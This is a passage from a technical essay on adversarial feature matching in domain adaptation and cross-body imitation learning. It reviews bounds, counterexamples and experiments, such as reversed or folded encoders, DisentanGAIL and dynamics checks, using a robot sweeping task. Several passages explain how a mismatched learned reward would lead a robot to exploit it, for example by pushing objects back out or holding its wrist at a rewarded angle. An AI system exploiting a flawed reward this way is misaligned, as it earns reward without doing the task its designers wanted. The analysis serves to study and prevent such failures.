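Tachet des Combes and colleagues made similar changes to the source in transfers between MNIST and USPS, keeping only 30% of the images from the first half of the classes:

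| Training method | Target accuracy, original source | Target accuracy, unbalanced source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.17% | 75.67% |
| Adversarial matching | 93.15% | 83.24% |
| Matching with source classes reweighted to the target's shares | 95.31% | 94.41% |

Adversarial matching lost about ten points when the source classes were unbalanced. Correcting the class shares in the adversary's loss recovered nearly all of that, so the difference in shares probably caused the drop. The correction used the true target shares, which an engineer without target labels would have to estimate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues found that the matching objective merged classes common in the target with classes rare there.

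Matching still beat no adaptation by almost eight points on the unbalanced data. This is possible because matching can remove more error than it forces, and because the features need not match completely. If the classes were otherwise equally common, exact matching would have forced the source and target errors to sum to roughly 0.27. The actual target error was about 0.17, so unless the network did badly on the source domain, its features still differed between domains. These accuracies are also the best reached at any point in training, before accuracy finished declining, and picking that point requires target labels.

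### When the minimum is zero

If progress has the same distribution on both bodies, the bound is zero, but the error may not be. Zhao and colleagues built an example with equal label shares and perfectly matched features in which every predictor has a joint error of 1, because the encoder matches each class in one domain with the opposite class in the other. The bound is also uninformative when the features differ between the bodies at least as much as the labels do.

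Equal shares may help explain a case where marginal matching worked well. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trains reward models to score text responses, using human preferences from one domain and unlabelled responses from another. Its method, DIAL, adds two small outputs to a language model. One is a reward, trained to be higher for the response people chose than for the one they rejected. The other is a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' features, and training reduces that distance.

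| Transfer | Measure | Source preferences only | With matching | Trained on target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formally rewritten posts to the originals | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays | Rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

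In the first three transfers, the data consist of pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. Half of the responses are therefore "good" in both domains, so the share bound implies no error. Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, so a distorted scale would not lower it as long as the order within each pair stayed the same.

This balance explains why matching didn't have to hurt, but the gains in the first two rows probably came from the domains having nearly the same content. Wu and Choudhury made the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by translating the English posts, and the formal data by having a language model rewrite the informal posts. Fragments and essays differ much more, and for that pair matching closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on target preferences. A simpler method without matching did slightly better on the same measure.

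None of these experiments varied the share of good responses, so the effect of balance is untested. Wu and Choudhury ran another experiment without balanced responses. They repeatedly adapted a reward model to the responses of a chatbot that was learning to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The target data contained one response per request, so nothing kept the share of good responses at half, and that share changed as the chatbot improved. The chatbot still learned faster than with a fixed reward model. This is the closest parallel to a robot learning from its own attempts, but the adapted model also received extra reward training, which may explain some of the difference.

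Wu and Choudhury support their method with a theorem that bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the domains. The bound has no joint-error term. The proof reduces pairs of responses to a distribution over single responses, which doesn't record which response people preferred. If the preferred and rejected responses in the target swapped positions in feature space, the distance between the domains would stay the same, but the model would get almost every comparison wrong. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this risk among the method's limitations. Their example is a task of picking the odd item out of a list. A model trained on lists of fruit with one vegetable could align the two domains' features and still learn to reward whatever is not a fruit. On target lists of vegetables with one fruit, that reward favors the wrong items.

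## Can matching pair the wrong states when progress is distributed alike?

Matching can pair the wrong states even when progress is distributed alike, and the resulting error can be as large as possible. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the joint error after matching is 1. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. Half of the inputs in each domain have label 1, so there is no label shift. Before matching, the rule "answer 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere" makes no mistakes in either domain.

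The encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. The features from both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But a given feature has opposite labels in the two domains. Features above 1/2, for example, have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Any prediction is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, and a predictor's two error rates add up to 1. A predictor that is wrong on 10% of source inputs is wrong on 90% of target inputs.

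For the robot version, let progress p be uniform from 0 to 1 on both bodies, and let the encoder output p for the hand and 1 − p for the gripper. The feature distributions match, and the predictor h(z) = z makes no error on the hand. On the gripper its error is |1 − 2p|, which averages 0.5, while guessing 0.5 for every frame would give an average error of only 0.25. If the goal is z\* = 1 and κ = 1, the gripper's reward is −p², so the robot gets more reward for pushing objects back out of the zone.

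The reversed encoder in the first section matched the features because the two bodies' progress distributions were mirror images. Here the distributions are identical, so the minimum error due to label shift is zero. Even if an engineer recorded or reweighted frames until every level of progress was equally common on both bodies, the reversed encoder would still match the features perfectly.

### Other pairings that match

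If an encoder's features match, they still match after the gripper's features are rearranged in any way that leaves their overall distribution unchanged. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a measure-preserving automorphism. For a single feature, one example swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on. *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) proves that any continuous distribution with positive density over a connected region without holes has at least one such rearrangement besides leaving everything in place. The paper studies image translation, where methods based on matching can turn a handwritten digit into a rotated picture of a different digit.

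When a distribution consists of separate levels, two equally common levels can trade places, as *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) points out. Suppose both bodies have 25 frames at each stage of sweeping, and the encoder outputs the correct progress except that it swaps two of the gripper's stages:

| Objects in the zone (gripper) | Correct feature | Reward | Feature with stages swapped | Reward |
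|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −0.44 | 2/3 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −0.11 | 1/3 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The features match, and a predictor of whether the task is finished makes no mistakes on either body. Predicted progress is wrong by 1/3 on half of the gripper frames, so the average error on gripper frames is 1/6. But the reward drops when the gripper delivers its second object. A robot that looks only a step or two ahead would stop after the first object, while one that plans far ahead would accept the drop to reach the finish if it had already found the finish by trial and error.

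A folded encoder makes a half-finished task look finished. Suppose the gripper's feature is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is task progress, so it rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the task and falls back to 0 over the second. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the feature is too. Yet the gripper earns its highest reward at the halfway point, and its predicted progress is off by 1/3 on average.

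### The term that unlabelled data cannot reveal

Zhao and colleagues also proved an upper bound with a separate term for this kind of failure. Let f_S(z) be the true label that goes with feature z on the source, and f_T(z) the true label on the target. For any predictor h:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S, T) + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

Here d is a divergence between the two feature distributions. The last term is the average gap between the two labelling functions over source features or over target features, whichever is smaller. It replaces λ, the joint error of the best shared predictor. The labels can take any value from 0 to 1, so the bound covers partial progress.

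The proof compares both h and f_T with the source labels, f_S. On gripper frames, the error of h is at most its average distance from f_S plus the average distance from f_S to f_T. On hand frames, the average distance from h to f_S is the hand error, and switching to gripper frames can increase it by at most d. Making the switch at a different point in the proof gives the version averaged over hand frames.

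If the feature distributions match exactly and h makes no errors on the hand, then h equals f_S wherever features occur. The gripper's error therefore equals the gap between the labelling functions, which is 1 in Zhao and colleagues' example, 1/2 for the reversed robot encoder, 1/3 for the folded encoder and 1/6 for the encoder with swapped stages.

An engineer without gripper labels can estimate the first two terms of the bound but not the gap. If the labels on Zhao and colleagues' target inputs are reversed, so that inputs above 3/2 are now labelled 1, the unlabelled inputs stay the same, and a given training method produces the same predictor. At every target input, that predictor is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its two error rates add up to 1 and at least one is 50% or higher. Collecting more frames makes the estimates of the first two terms more precise, but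 the frames still fit both labellings. Choosing between the labellings requires an assumption about how pictures relate to progress or additional information.

### Is the simplest encoder the right one?

One common assumption is that the right encoder is simple or smooth. A single network processes the pictures of both bodies, and an object in the zone looks much the same next to a hand or a gripper. If the network learns to detect objects in the zone from pictures of the hand, it will probably detect them in pictures of the gripper too. To reverse the count for the gripper, it would have to recognize the gripper and process those pictures differently. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (2017) builds on a similar principle, a form of Occam's razor, for problems where many mappings match the two distributions.

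In Zhao and colleagues' domains, the result depends on which inputs the encoder pairs. The encoder |x − 1/2| folds the number line midway between the domains and maps each domain evenly onto the interval from 1/2 to 3/2. In both domains, the label is 1 for features below 1, so one predictor can be perfect on both. This encoder is simpler than the one that adds 1 in one domain and subtracts 1 in the other, because it has a single bend, while the other needs a jump or two bends. But if the target labels are reversed, the simpler encoder has a joint error of 1 and the other has a joint error of 0.

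Cameras could cause the same problem. Suppose the hand's camera shows objects moving from left to right into the zone, while the gripper's camera is across the table and shows them moving from right to left. A very simple encoder could output how far right the objects appear, but this output would rise with progress on the hand and fall with progress on the gripper.

### One known pair

Very little extra information can be enough. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that if progress p is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the only smooth, invertible maps that preserve this distribution send p to itself or to 1 − p. These maps agree only at 1/2, so one pair of frames known to show equal progress determines which is correct, unless both frames are exactly halfway. The theorem extends to many dimensions if each input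 feature affects only a few output features.

In a test that translated digits into rotated digits, using one known pair gave an error of 0.20, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for methods that relied on matching. A method that used the digit label of every image had an error of 0.35. Translating outlines of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs.

The theorem fits a hand and a gripper less well because it assumes an exact one-to-one correspondence between the domains, and many hand poses have no gripper equivalent. If the encoder need not be smooth and invertible, the choice of paired frames also matters. A pair of starting frames rules out the reversed encoder but not the folded one, which also gives the start a value of 0. A pair of finished frames rules out both, but neither pair rules out the encoder with swapped stages, because it gives the correct values at the start and the finish.

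### Transitions instead of single frames

A single frame doesn't show which way a task is going. In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) train a classifier to tell the learner from the expert using pairs of successive features, both computed with the same encoder. Suppose the hand's features rise over time. If the encoder reverses the gripper's features, they fall as the gripper makes progress, which makes the reversal easy to detect. In Stadie and colleagues' third-person experiments, the domain classifier received only one frame at a time, so it could not use the direction of change.

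The clue helps only if the gripper's data mostly show progress. An appendix to *Learn what matters* gives an example in which the expert's number always falls from one step to the next and the learner's always rises. Matching the transitions then forces a straight-line encoder to have a negative slope. If the gripper's recordings mostly showed objects leaving the zone, perhaps because the robot was resetting the table between attempts, matching transitions would force the encoder to reverse progress.

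In imitation learning, the policy changes too. A robot with a reversed encoder could match the hand's rising features by learning to undo the task. This is difficult with sweeping, mainly because each attempt starts with an empty zone and there is nothing to undo.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their method on a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker and half-cheetah, each learning to move forward from another's demonstrations. The hopper and the walker covered about half the distance they cover when trained on their true rewards, and the half-cheetah covered about 13% of the expert's distance. In tests on the hopper and the half-cheetah, results were much worse when the classifier was given single states instead of transitions.

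### Known dynamics

The effects of actions provide another check. *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) translates observations and actions from one domain into states and actions in another. A model of the second domain predicts the next state, and training requires this prediction to agree with the translation of the next observation.

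Whether this catches a reversed encoder depends on how actions are translated between the bodies. Suppose action a changes progress from p to p + a on both bodies. If the actions are known to correspond, the model predicts that the next feature will be 1 − p + a, but the encoder outputs 1 − p − a, and the mismatch reveals the error. If training can also translate a into −a, the prediction matches the output and the reversal goes undetected. Asymmetric physics would still expose it, for example if the gripper cannot retrieve objects once they fall into a bin.

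In the tests below, both domains had the same actions. The task was to work out a robot's state from images, without any image-state pairs. The comparison method, CycleGAN, matches distributions and requires that translating a sample to the other domain and back recovers the original.

| Robot | Error of a random mapping | Error with CycleGAN | Error with the dynamics check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated half-cheetah | 2.18 | 2.07 | 0.57 |
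| Simulated finger spinning an object | 1.61 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| Simulated reaching arm | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Real arm, random movements | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.025 |

On the simulated robots, matching was little better than a random mapping, and sometimes worse. Adding the dynamics reduced the error by roughly three-quarters or more.

Transfer between bodies is harder because the model must also learn to translate actions. A policy that scored 6,270 on a two-legged cheetah scored 2,471 on a three-legged one, compared with −43 when CycleGAN was used. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues initialized the action translation by copying the actions of the joints the two bodies share, which probably helped exclude wrong pairings.

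A translation can pass the dynamics check at every step and still pair the wrong states. In *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) consider two recordings of equal length from each body, where a translation can pass the check while matching each recording with the wrong counterpart. If one recording shows a successful sweep and the other a sweep that misses the zone, the swap pairs a finished task with one that has made no progress. To resolve the ambiguity, they have people rate how similar two states are in some simple respect, such as the robot's location. For sweeping, the natural choice would be the number of objects in the zone, which amounts to labelling progress.

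### When can two decision processes be aligned?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, give a formal account of when two bodies' behavior corresponds. They describe each body and task as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states and actions, the effect of each action, and the reward. An alignment consists of one map for states and one for actions. The maps form a "reduction" from the robot's process to the expert's if they meet three conditions:

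- If a robot's state and action map to an optimal choice for the expert, they are also an optimal choice for the robot.
- Every state and action in the expert's optimal behavior has a robot counterpart.
- Along optimal behavior, acting and then translating the new state gives the same result as translating first and then acting.

Two processes are alignable if either one reduces to the other. When the robot's process reduces to the expert's, the robot can act optimally by translating its state into the expert's, choosing the action the expert would take there, and translating that action back. The first condition excludes the reversed encoder even if the physics is symmetric, because a reversal would match the expert's optimal push into the zone with the robot pushing an object out.

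Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, maps form a reduction if the robot performs optimally and its translated transitions (state, action and next state) have the same distribution as the expert's. The training method learns what is optimal for the robot from the robot's own demonstrations of related tasks, which an engineer with only human videos doesn't have.

Several reductions can also be valid. An arm reaching for a goal straight ahead may have a mirror-image alignment that works equally well, and adding a task with a goal on the left would rule it out. Shrestha and Fu similarly match several subsets of the data separately, because a rearrangement that preserves one subset's distribution is unlikely to preserve them all. Splitting frames by task would not be enough to determine the direction of progress, though, because if progress is uniform within every task, the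 reversed encoder also matches each task separately.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated arms, pendulums and snakes. For a two-jointed arm described from two viewpoints, their state map had an error of 0.092, while the best alternative had 5.12. They also ran Stadie and colleagues' method, which succeeded at reaching when the viewpoints differed by 30 degrees but failed at tracing letters when they differed by 180 degrees. A 180-degree change can reverse a direction, although the two tests also used different tasks.

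The theory applies only where the two bodies' optimal behaviors share enough structure. A robot cannot align with a person if the task needs joints that only the person has. The problem is milder in sweeping, where a hand that gathers all three objects in one stroke never passes through a state with one or two objects in the zone. Its demonstrations therefore contain no states to pair with the gripper's states at those stages.

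### Which correspondence is the right one?

Even with full knowledge of both bodies, it can still be unclear which states should be matched. Franzmeyer and colleagues call cross-domain imitation "under-defined" and give the example of a humanoid robot imitating a cheetah. The robot could crawl, which copies the gait, or walk, which moves it in the same direction. Both make progress if the task is to cover ground, but walking makes none if the task is to crawl.

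Their method selects which of the expert's state variables to imitate. It pairs randomly chosen states from the demonstrations to create fake transitions, then measures how well each variable distinguishes real transitions from fake ones. The variables that do this best become the features. For the runners, these described the position of the torso. With three variables, the hopper and the half-cheetah lay on the floor and pushed themselves forward. With six or more, they kept their torsos off the ground for longer, as the demonstrators did, but generally covered less distance.

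In the simulated sweeping task, the method selected nine variables: the horizontal and vertical positions of the three objects and their distances from the zone. The gripper and the long stick each learned from the other's demonstrations and came close to the maximum score. They scored higher than with a version of Zakka and colleagues' method that used every state variable. Both methods rewarded closeness to the average final state, and the simulator supplied object positions that mean the same thing on every body. The experiment therefore tested the choice of variables more than the ability to find a correspondence. Franzmeyer and colleagues say that high-dimensional observations, such as camera images, would require further work.

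## When does an adversary erase progress along with the body?

If the demonstrations show mostly finished tasks and the learner's own attempts show mostly unfinished ones, progress helps identify which body is in the picture. Training that removes every clue to the body must then remove or distort information about progress too. Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) made this point in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, using a task small enough to check by counting.

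### A task with two bits

Each observation in the toy task consists of two bits. The first is 1 in the expert's domain and 0 in the learner's. The second is 1 if the agent is at the target. For every 12 frames, half from each domain, the counts are:

| Domain | At the target | Not at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4 | 2 |
| Learner | 1 | 5 |

Four of the five frames at the target come from the expert, so a frame there has a 4/5 chance of being the expert's. A frame away from the target has a 2/7 chance. Without the second bit, the chance would be 1/2 for any frame.

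Cetin and Celiktutan consider a deterministic encoder, the kind Stadie and colleagues used, and require its features to carry no information about the domain. They reason that such an encoder must ignore the first bit, so its features can depend only on the second. If the features differed between the second bit's two values, observing them would change the probability that a frame is the expert's from 1/2 to 4/5 or 2/7, so they would carry information about the domain. The features must therefore be the same whether or not the agent has reached the target.

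The first step of this argument omits reversed encoders, which use the domain bit without revealing it. If the learner were at the target in two of its six frames, an encoder that reversed the learner's progress would match the feature distributions. This can't happen in the toy task because the expert's frames split into four and two and the learner's into one and five, so only a constant feature matches.

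The expert is at the target in 4/6 of its frames and the learner in 1/6, so by the bound from unequal shares, matching forces the two error rates to add up to at least 1/2. With a constant feature, the total is at least 5/6, because the best predictor always outputs "not at the target", which is wrong on 4/6 of the expert's frames and 1/6 of the learner's.

An encoder that could make random choices would reach the minimum by passing on the second bit unchanged, except that it would report "at the target" for a randomly chosen three-fifths of the learner's off-target frames. Camera images contain plenty of irrelevant detail that could stand in for the random choice, so with real images matching may garble progress on the learner alone instead of erasing it on both bodies.

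### Allowing some information about the body

An encoder that outputs only the second bit would be ideal here. How much information about the domain it carries, out of a maximum of 1 bit, depends on how often the learner reaches the target:

| Learner frames at the target (of 6) | Information about the domain (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0 |

A strict ban on domain information therefore excludes the ideal encoder until the learner is at the target as often as the expert. Cetin and Celiktutan replaced the ban with two limits in a method they call DisentanGAIL:

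- On task data, meaning the expert's demonstrations and the learner's attempts, the features may carry just under 1 bit about the domain. The implemented limit is 0.99.
- On random data, recorded while neither body attempts the task, the features may carry almost none. The implemented limit is 0.001.

The encoder learns from the random data which clues to remove. A feature that responds to metal fingers identifies the gripper even when it moves at random, so it breaks the random-data limit. A feature that responds to reaching the target stays within the limit if both bodies reach the target equally often by accident. The encoder can then use that feature on the task data, even though it helps identify the domain there.

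The task-data limit of 0.99 bits is very loose by itself. With equal numbers of frames from each domain, features that a classifier could use to identify the body correctly 99.9% of the time would carry about 0.989 bits and would pass. But the training penalty is the estimated information multiplied by a weight, so it pushes the information down even below the limit. The weight increases by half when the estimate exceeds the limit and shrinks by a third when the estimate drops below half the limit.

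The estimate comes from two networks trained to detect a link between features and domain. Training uses the higher of their estimates, because an encoder can learn features whose link to the domain a single network fails to detect.

### Does random behavior show equal progress?

Matching features only on random data assumes that progress is distributed alike for both bodies when neither is attempting the task. In sweeping, the zone might contain at least one object in 30% of frames when a hand moves at random, but in only 5% when a gripper does. If the features match on those recordings, any predictor that uses them to tell whether the zone contains an object must have error rates on the two bodies that sum to at least 0.25. The random data would then have the same problem of unequal progress that the method was meant to avoid in the task data.

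If neither body ever gets an object into the zone, the assumption holds exactly. But every random frame then shows an empty zone, so these frames don't constrain how the encoder represents one, two or three objects in the zone. An encoder could satisfy the random-data limit and still swap two of the gripper's later stages.

Cetin and Celiktutan did not test the assumption directly. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2023) later tested Cetin and Celiktutan's method on tasks where the assumption clearly fails. In one task, a cart starts with its pole upright and has to keep it there. In others, the pole starts out of balance and the agent has to swing it up. Random movement therefore produces upright poles much more often in the first task, and matching the random data would pair some upright poles with hanging ones.

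The 2021 method did far worse on these transfers than Choi and colleagues' new method. That is weak evidence against the assumption, because the new method also uses random data from both bodies and has a term that pulls their average features together. The 2021 method also fails when neither pole starts upright. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* that it scored 1.65 when transferring from a pendulum to a cart that swings up its pole, and 5.99 in the other direction. Choi and colleagues' method scored 529 and 647. Unequal progress in the random data may have contributed to the failures, but something else must also have gone wrong.

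### What the 2021 experiments found

Cetin and Celiktutan used six families of simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching with a flat arm, running with a one-legged hopper or a half-cheetah, and pushing an object or striking a ball with a seven-jointed arm. In each family, they trained an expert on one version and a learner on another. For example, the reaching arms had two or three links and were viewed by cameras 14.1 degrees apart, and the two hoppers differed by a joint in the thigh. The learner saw only images of the expert and had no access to the true reward.

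Scores run from 0 for random behavior to 1 for the expert, averaged over five runs. These are the results with both body and appearance changed:

| Method | Pendulum | Reacher | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Pusher | Striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.749 | 0.712 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Task-data limit only, no random data | 0.887 | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.707 |
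| Domain-confusion loss instead of limits | 0.786 | 0.523 | 0.619 | 0.486 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| No constraint, no random data | 0.682 | 0.186 | 0.543 | 0.247 | 0.657 | 0.504 |

Stadie and colleagues used the domain-confusion loss, a weighted penalty, in place of a strict ban. It did better than no constraint in all six families, so it cannot have erased everything useful. But it did worse than the two limits in all six, even though both versions had the random data.

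The comparison with the unconstrained version is harder to interpret because only the full method used the random recordings as extra examples of non-expert behavior. The effect of the task-data limit is clearest when comparing the two versions without random data, where the limit raised the reacher's score from 0.186 to 0.578.

On the reacher, the domain-confusion version fell much further behind the full method when the camera changed than when the number of links changed. It scored 0.867 against the full method's 0.941 when only the number of links changed, and 0.550 against 0.885 when only the camera changed.

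Each score is the best the learner had reached so far in training, and picking that point requires the true reward. The scores also measure behavior, not whether the features represent progress the same way for learner and expert. To check the features roughly, Cetin and Celiktutan paired a few learner frames with the expert frames whose features were closest. With the two limits, the paired frames in the pusher and striker tasks appeared to match in hand and object position. With the domain-confusion loss, they did not consistently match in object position, and the features seemed to reflect the arm's appearance instead. Progress in these two tasks depends largely on the object's position, so the result is consistent with the loss removing information about progress and keeping some about the body, though the paired frames are too few to tell how often that happened.

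### Tighter limits

If removing domain information also removes progress, lowering the task-data limit should lower the information about progress. Cetin and Celiktutan checked this on the pendulum and the reacher by estimating how much the features revealed about the true reward, which they used as a stand-in for progress. Tighter limits did go with less information about the reward. The effect on scores was mixed:

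| Task-data limit (bits) | Reacher score | Pendulum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| 0.75 | 0.897 | 0.772 |
| 0.50 | 0.837 | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 0.848 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 0.576 | 0.630 |

The reacher's score barely changed until the limit reached 0.01 bits. The pendulum's score fell earlier, but its standard errors were between 0.1 and 0.35, so the differences between neighboring rows could be noise. When only the pendulum's appearance changed, limits of 0.50 and 0.25 gave slightly better scores than 0.99.

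The toy task suggests why the sharp drop comes at the end. There, a limit of 0.25 bits excludes the ideal encoder only while the learner never reaches the target, but a limit of 0.01 bits excludes it until the learner has nearly caught up with the expert. Cetin and Celiktutan explain the difference between the two tasks similarly. A reacher moving at random passes through a wide range of progress levels, so features can show its progress without revealing much about the domain.

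### Harder tasks and rebuilt images

The 2021 reacher always had the same target, so the arm's position alone was enough to show progress. Choi and colleagues chose one of 16 targets at random for each attempt, so the same arm movement can be right or wrong depending on the target. Useful features have to capture how the arm's movement relates to the target. Choi and colleagues also lengthened the balancing tasks from 50 steps to 1,000.

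The earlier methods did well on the easy versions and poorly on the hard ones. When a three-link reacher learned from a two-link one, their performance improved at first and then declined. In Choi and colleagues' examples from this transfer, an earlier method gave a higher reward to an arm moving away from its target than to one moving toward it.

To see what the features had kept, Choi and colleagues trained a network to rebuild images from the features of Stadie and colleagues' method. For a reacher seen from a tilted camera, the rebuilt images were badly broken. Their own method trains the encoder so that its features, together with separate features for the domain, are enough to rebuild the picture. They added the parts of the method one at a time in a transfer from a three-link to a two-link reacher, where scores closer to zero are better:

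| Training objective | Score |
|---|---|
| Adversarial matching only | −10.7 |
| Plus rebuilding images and features | −6.0 |
| Plus rebuilding images after translating them to the other domain and back | −3.0 |
| Full method | −2.6 |

Most of the gain came from requirements that stop the encoder from discarding information, which suggests that erasure was a large part of the problem. It was probably not all of it, since Choi and colleagues also found that the earlier methods' features still separated the two domains. Being able to rebuild every picture from its features doesn't guarantee correct pairing, because an encoder could reverse the gripper's progress without losing any information.

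The gap was wider when the bodies differed more. In six transfers among a walker, a half-cheetah and a hopper, Kim, Lee and colleagues scored each method by forward speed. The 2021 method scored between −0.07 and 0.50, and their own method, which also rebuilds images, scored between 1.04 and 4.54. Their method also labels the expert's frames by time, so rebuilding images may not explain the whole gap.

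### A camera that cannot see the result

Progress can also disappear because one camera never records it. Suppose the hand's camera shows the whole zone, while the gripper's camera points at its wrist and never shows the objects. Suppose also that each of the four levels of progress is equally common on both bodies, so there is no label shift. The gripper's pictures vary with the lighting and the angle of the wrist, but not with the number of objects in the zone.

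No encoder can determine the gripper's progress from such pictures. At best, an encoder could keep counting objects for the hand and output a special value for the gripper that means "cannot tell". But that value identifies the gripper every time, so an adversary gives this encoder the maximum penalty. Exact matching leaves two kinds of solution.

One is to drop the count for both cameras. The hand's camera sees the objects perfectly well, but its features no longer show them.

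The other is to keep the count for the hand and spread the gripper's frames over the same four values according to something irrelevant, such as the angle of the wrist. If the angle is unrelated to progress, the average error in the gripper's predicted progress is 0.42, compared with 0.33 from guessing one half for every frame. A quarter of the gripper's frames are predicted to show a finished task, and three-quarters of those predictions are wrong. A robot trained with this prediction as its reward would learn to hold its wrist at the angle that the encoder maps to the finished value.

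Real cameras often capture some stages of a task and miss others. Liang and colleagues recorded a robot opening a drawer, placing a bottle opener inside and closing it. The front camera captured every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Most of the reward models they tested credited the attempt from the front view but not from the wrist view. Withholding credit is a reasonable response to missing evidence, but it means the same state gets different scores from different cameras.

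*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) measured how well reward models sort recordings of real robots into successes, partial successes and failures. Two existing single-view models were right less than 40% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The paper attributes this mainly to losing track of objects when something blocks the view. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 reached about 83%, so model quality may also have played a part. The paper's own model combines several views so that one camera can show what another misses.

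A model can avoid dropping the cue for every camera by keeping two sets of features. *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* (2024) trains one set to be similar across cameras and a second, private set to hold what only one camera shows. The robot's policy uses both. In the sweeping example, the object count would go into the private features of the hand's camera. This preserves the count but provides no way to measure progress from the gripper's camera.

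### Choosing where to watch from

If the problem comes from the camera's viewpoint, an engineer can move the camera. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that chooses the viewpoint for each demonstration. It watches its own attempts from the same viewpoints, so its classifiers can compare attempts and demonstrations seen from the same angle, without matching features across cameras.

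They first considered a true reward that is a weighted sum of some underlying quantities, with each camera showing certain weighted sums of the same quantities. If the cameras together determine every quantity, a learner whose long-run averages match the expert's in every view earns the same reward as the expert. Otherwise, the possible loss grows with how much the reward depends on what the cameras leave undetermined.

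The guarantee fails when the reward depends on a combination. Klein and colleagues prove this with an example that translates easily into sweeping. Take two objects, a reward of 1 only when both are in the zone, and two cameras that each show one object. Half of the expert's attempts end with both objects in the zone and half with neither. The learner always gets exactly one object in, each equally often:

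| | Camera 1 sees its object in the zone | Camera 2 sees its object in the zone | Both objects in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learner | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each camera's view of the learner perfectly matches its view of the expert, yet the learner never finishes the task. Together, the two cameras record all the relevant information. The error comes from comparing their views separately, so quantities that matter only in combination need to appear in the same view.

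Klein and colleagues then tested ways of choosing a view on two simulated tasks, moving a point and reaching with an arm. Some of the cameras were blind, meaning they showed nothing useful. One strategy favors views in which the classifier can most easily tell the learner from the expert, with a bonus for views it has rarely tried. The two look the same in a blind view, so the strategy should choose blind views less often over time. It did so only partly. When six of the eight views on the point task were blind, it chose a blind one 61.4% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing at random.

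Another strategy picks views that look unlike the others. It worked best on the reacher when five of the six views were blind and the useful one looked different, while choosing views at random failed to learn at all. When only one view was blind, it was the one that looked different, and the strategy did worst. How different a view looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it shows progress.

The classifier's design also mattered, and the best choice depended on the available views. On the point task with one blind view and views chosen at random, a separate classifier for each view gave the best results. A single classifier without information about which view its input came from was among the worst. The reacher's results in that setting were less clear because training was unstable. When the point task included duplicate views, the best combination by a wide margin was a single classifier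 that adjusts its processing to the view, with the strategy that favors easily distinguished views. That combination also did well on the point task with six blind views, where the same strategy failed with separate classifiers.

Other work moves the camera during the task. In *Observer-Actor* (2025), a person picks the viewpoint with the clearest, least obstructed view of the relevant parts of the task. At test time, one robot arm carries the camera to the closest viewpoint it can reach, and a second arm does the work. *Recovering the View* (2026) measures the benefit of moving the camera by comparing how much of the target is visible with how much would have been visible if the camera had stayed still. Both sides of the comparison include any movement of the objects, so the difference is due to the camera. For sweeping, the target would have to include the zone as well as the objects, because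 even a perfect view of an object does not show whether it has crossed a line outside the picture.

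## Does a fooled adversary show that the body is gone from the features?

An adversary that does no better than chance shows only that one classifier, at one point in training, could not tell the bodies apart. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to recover the author's race. After 50 rounds, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%.

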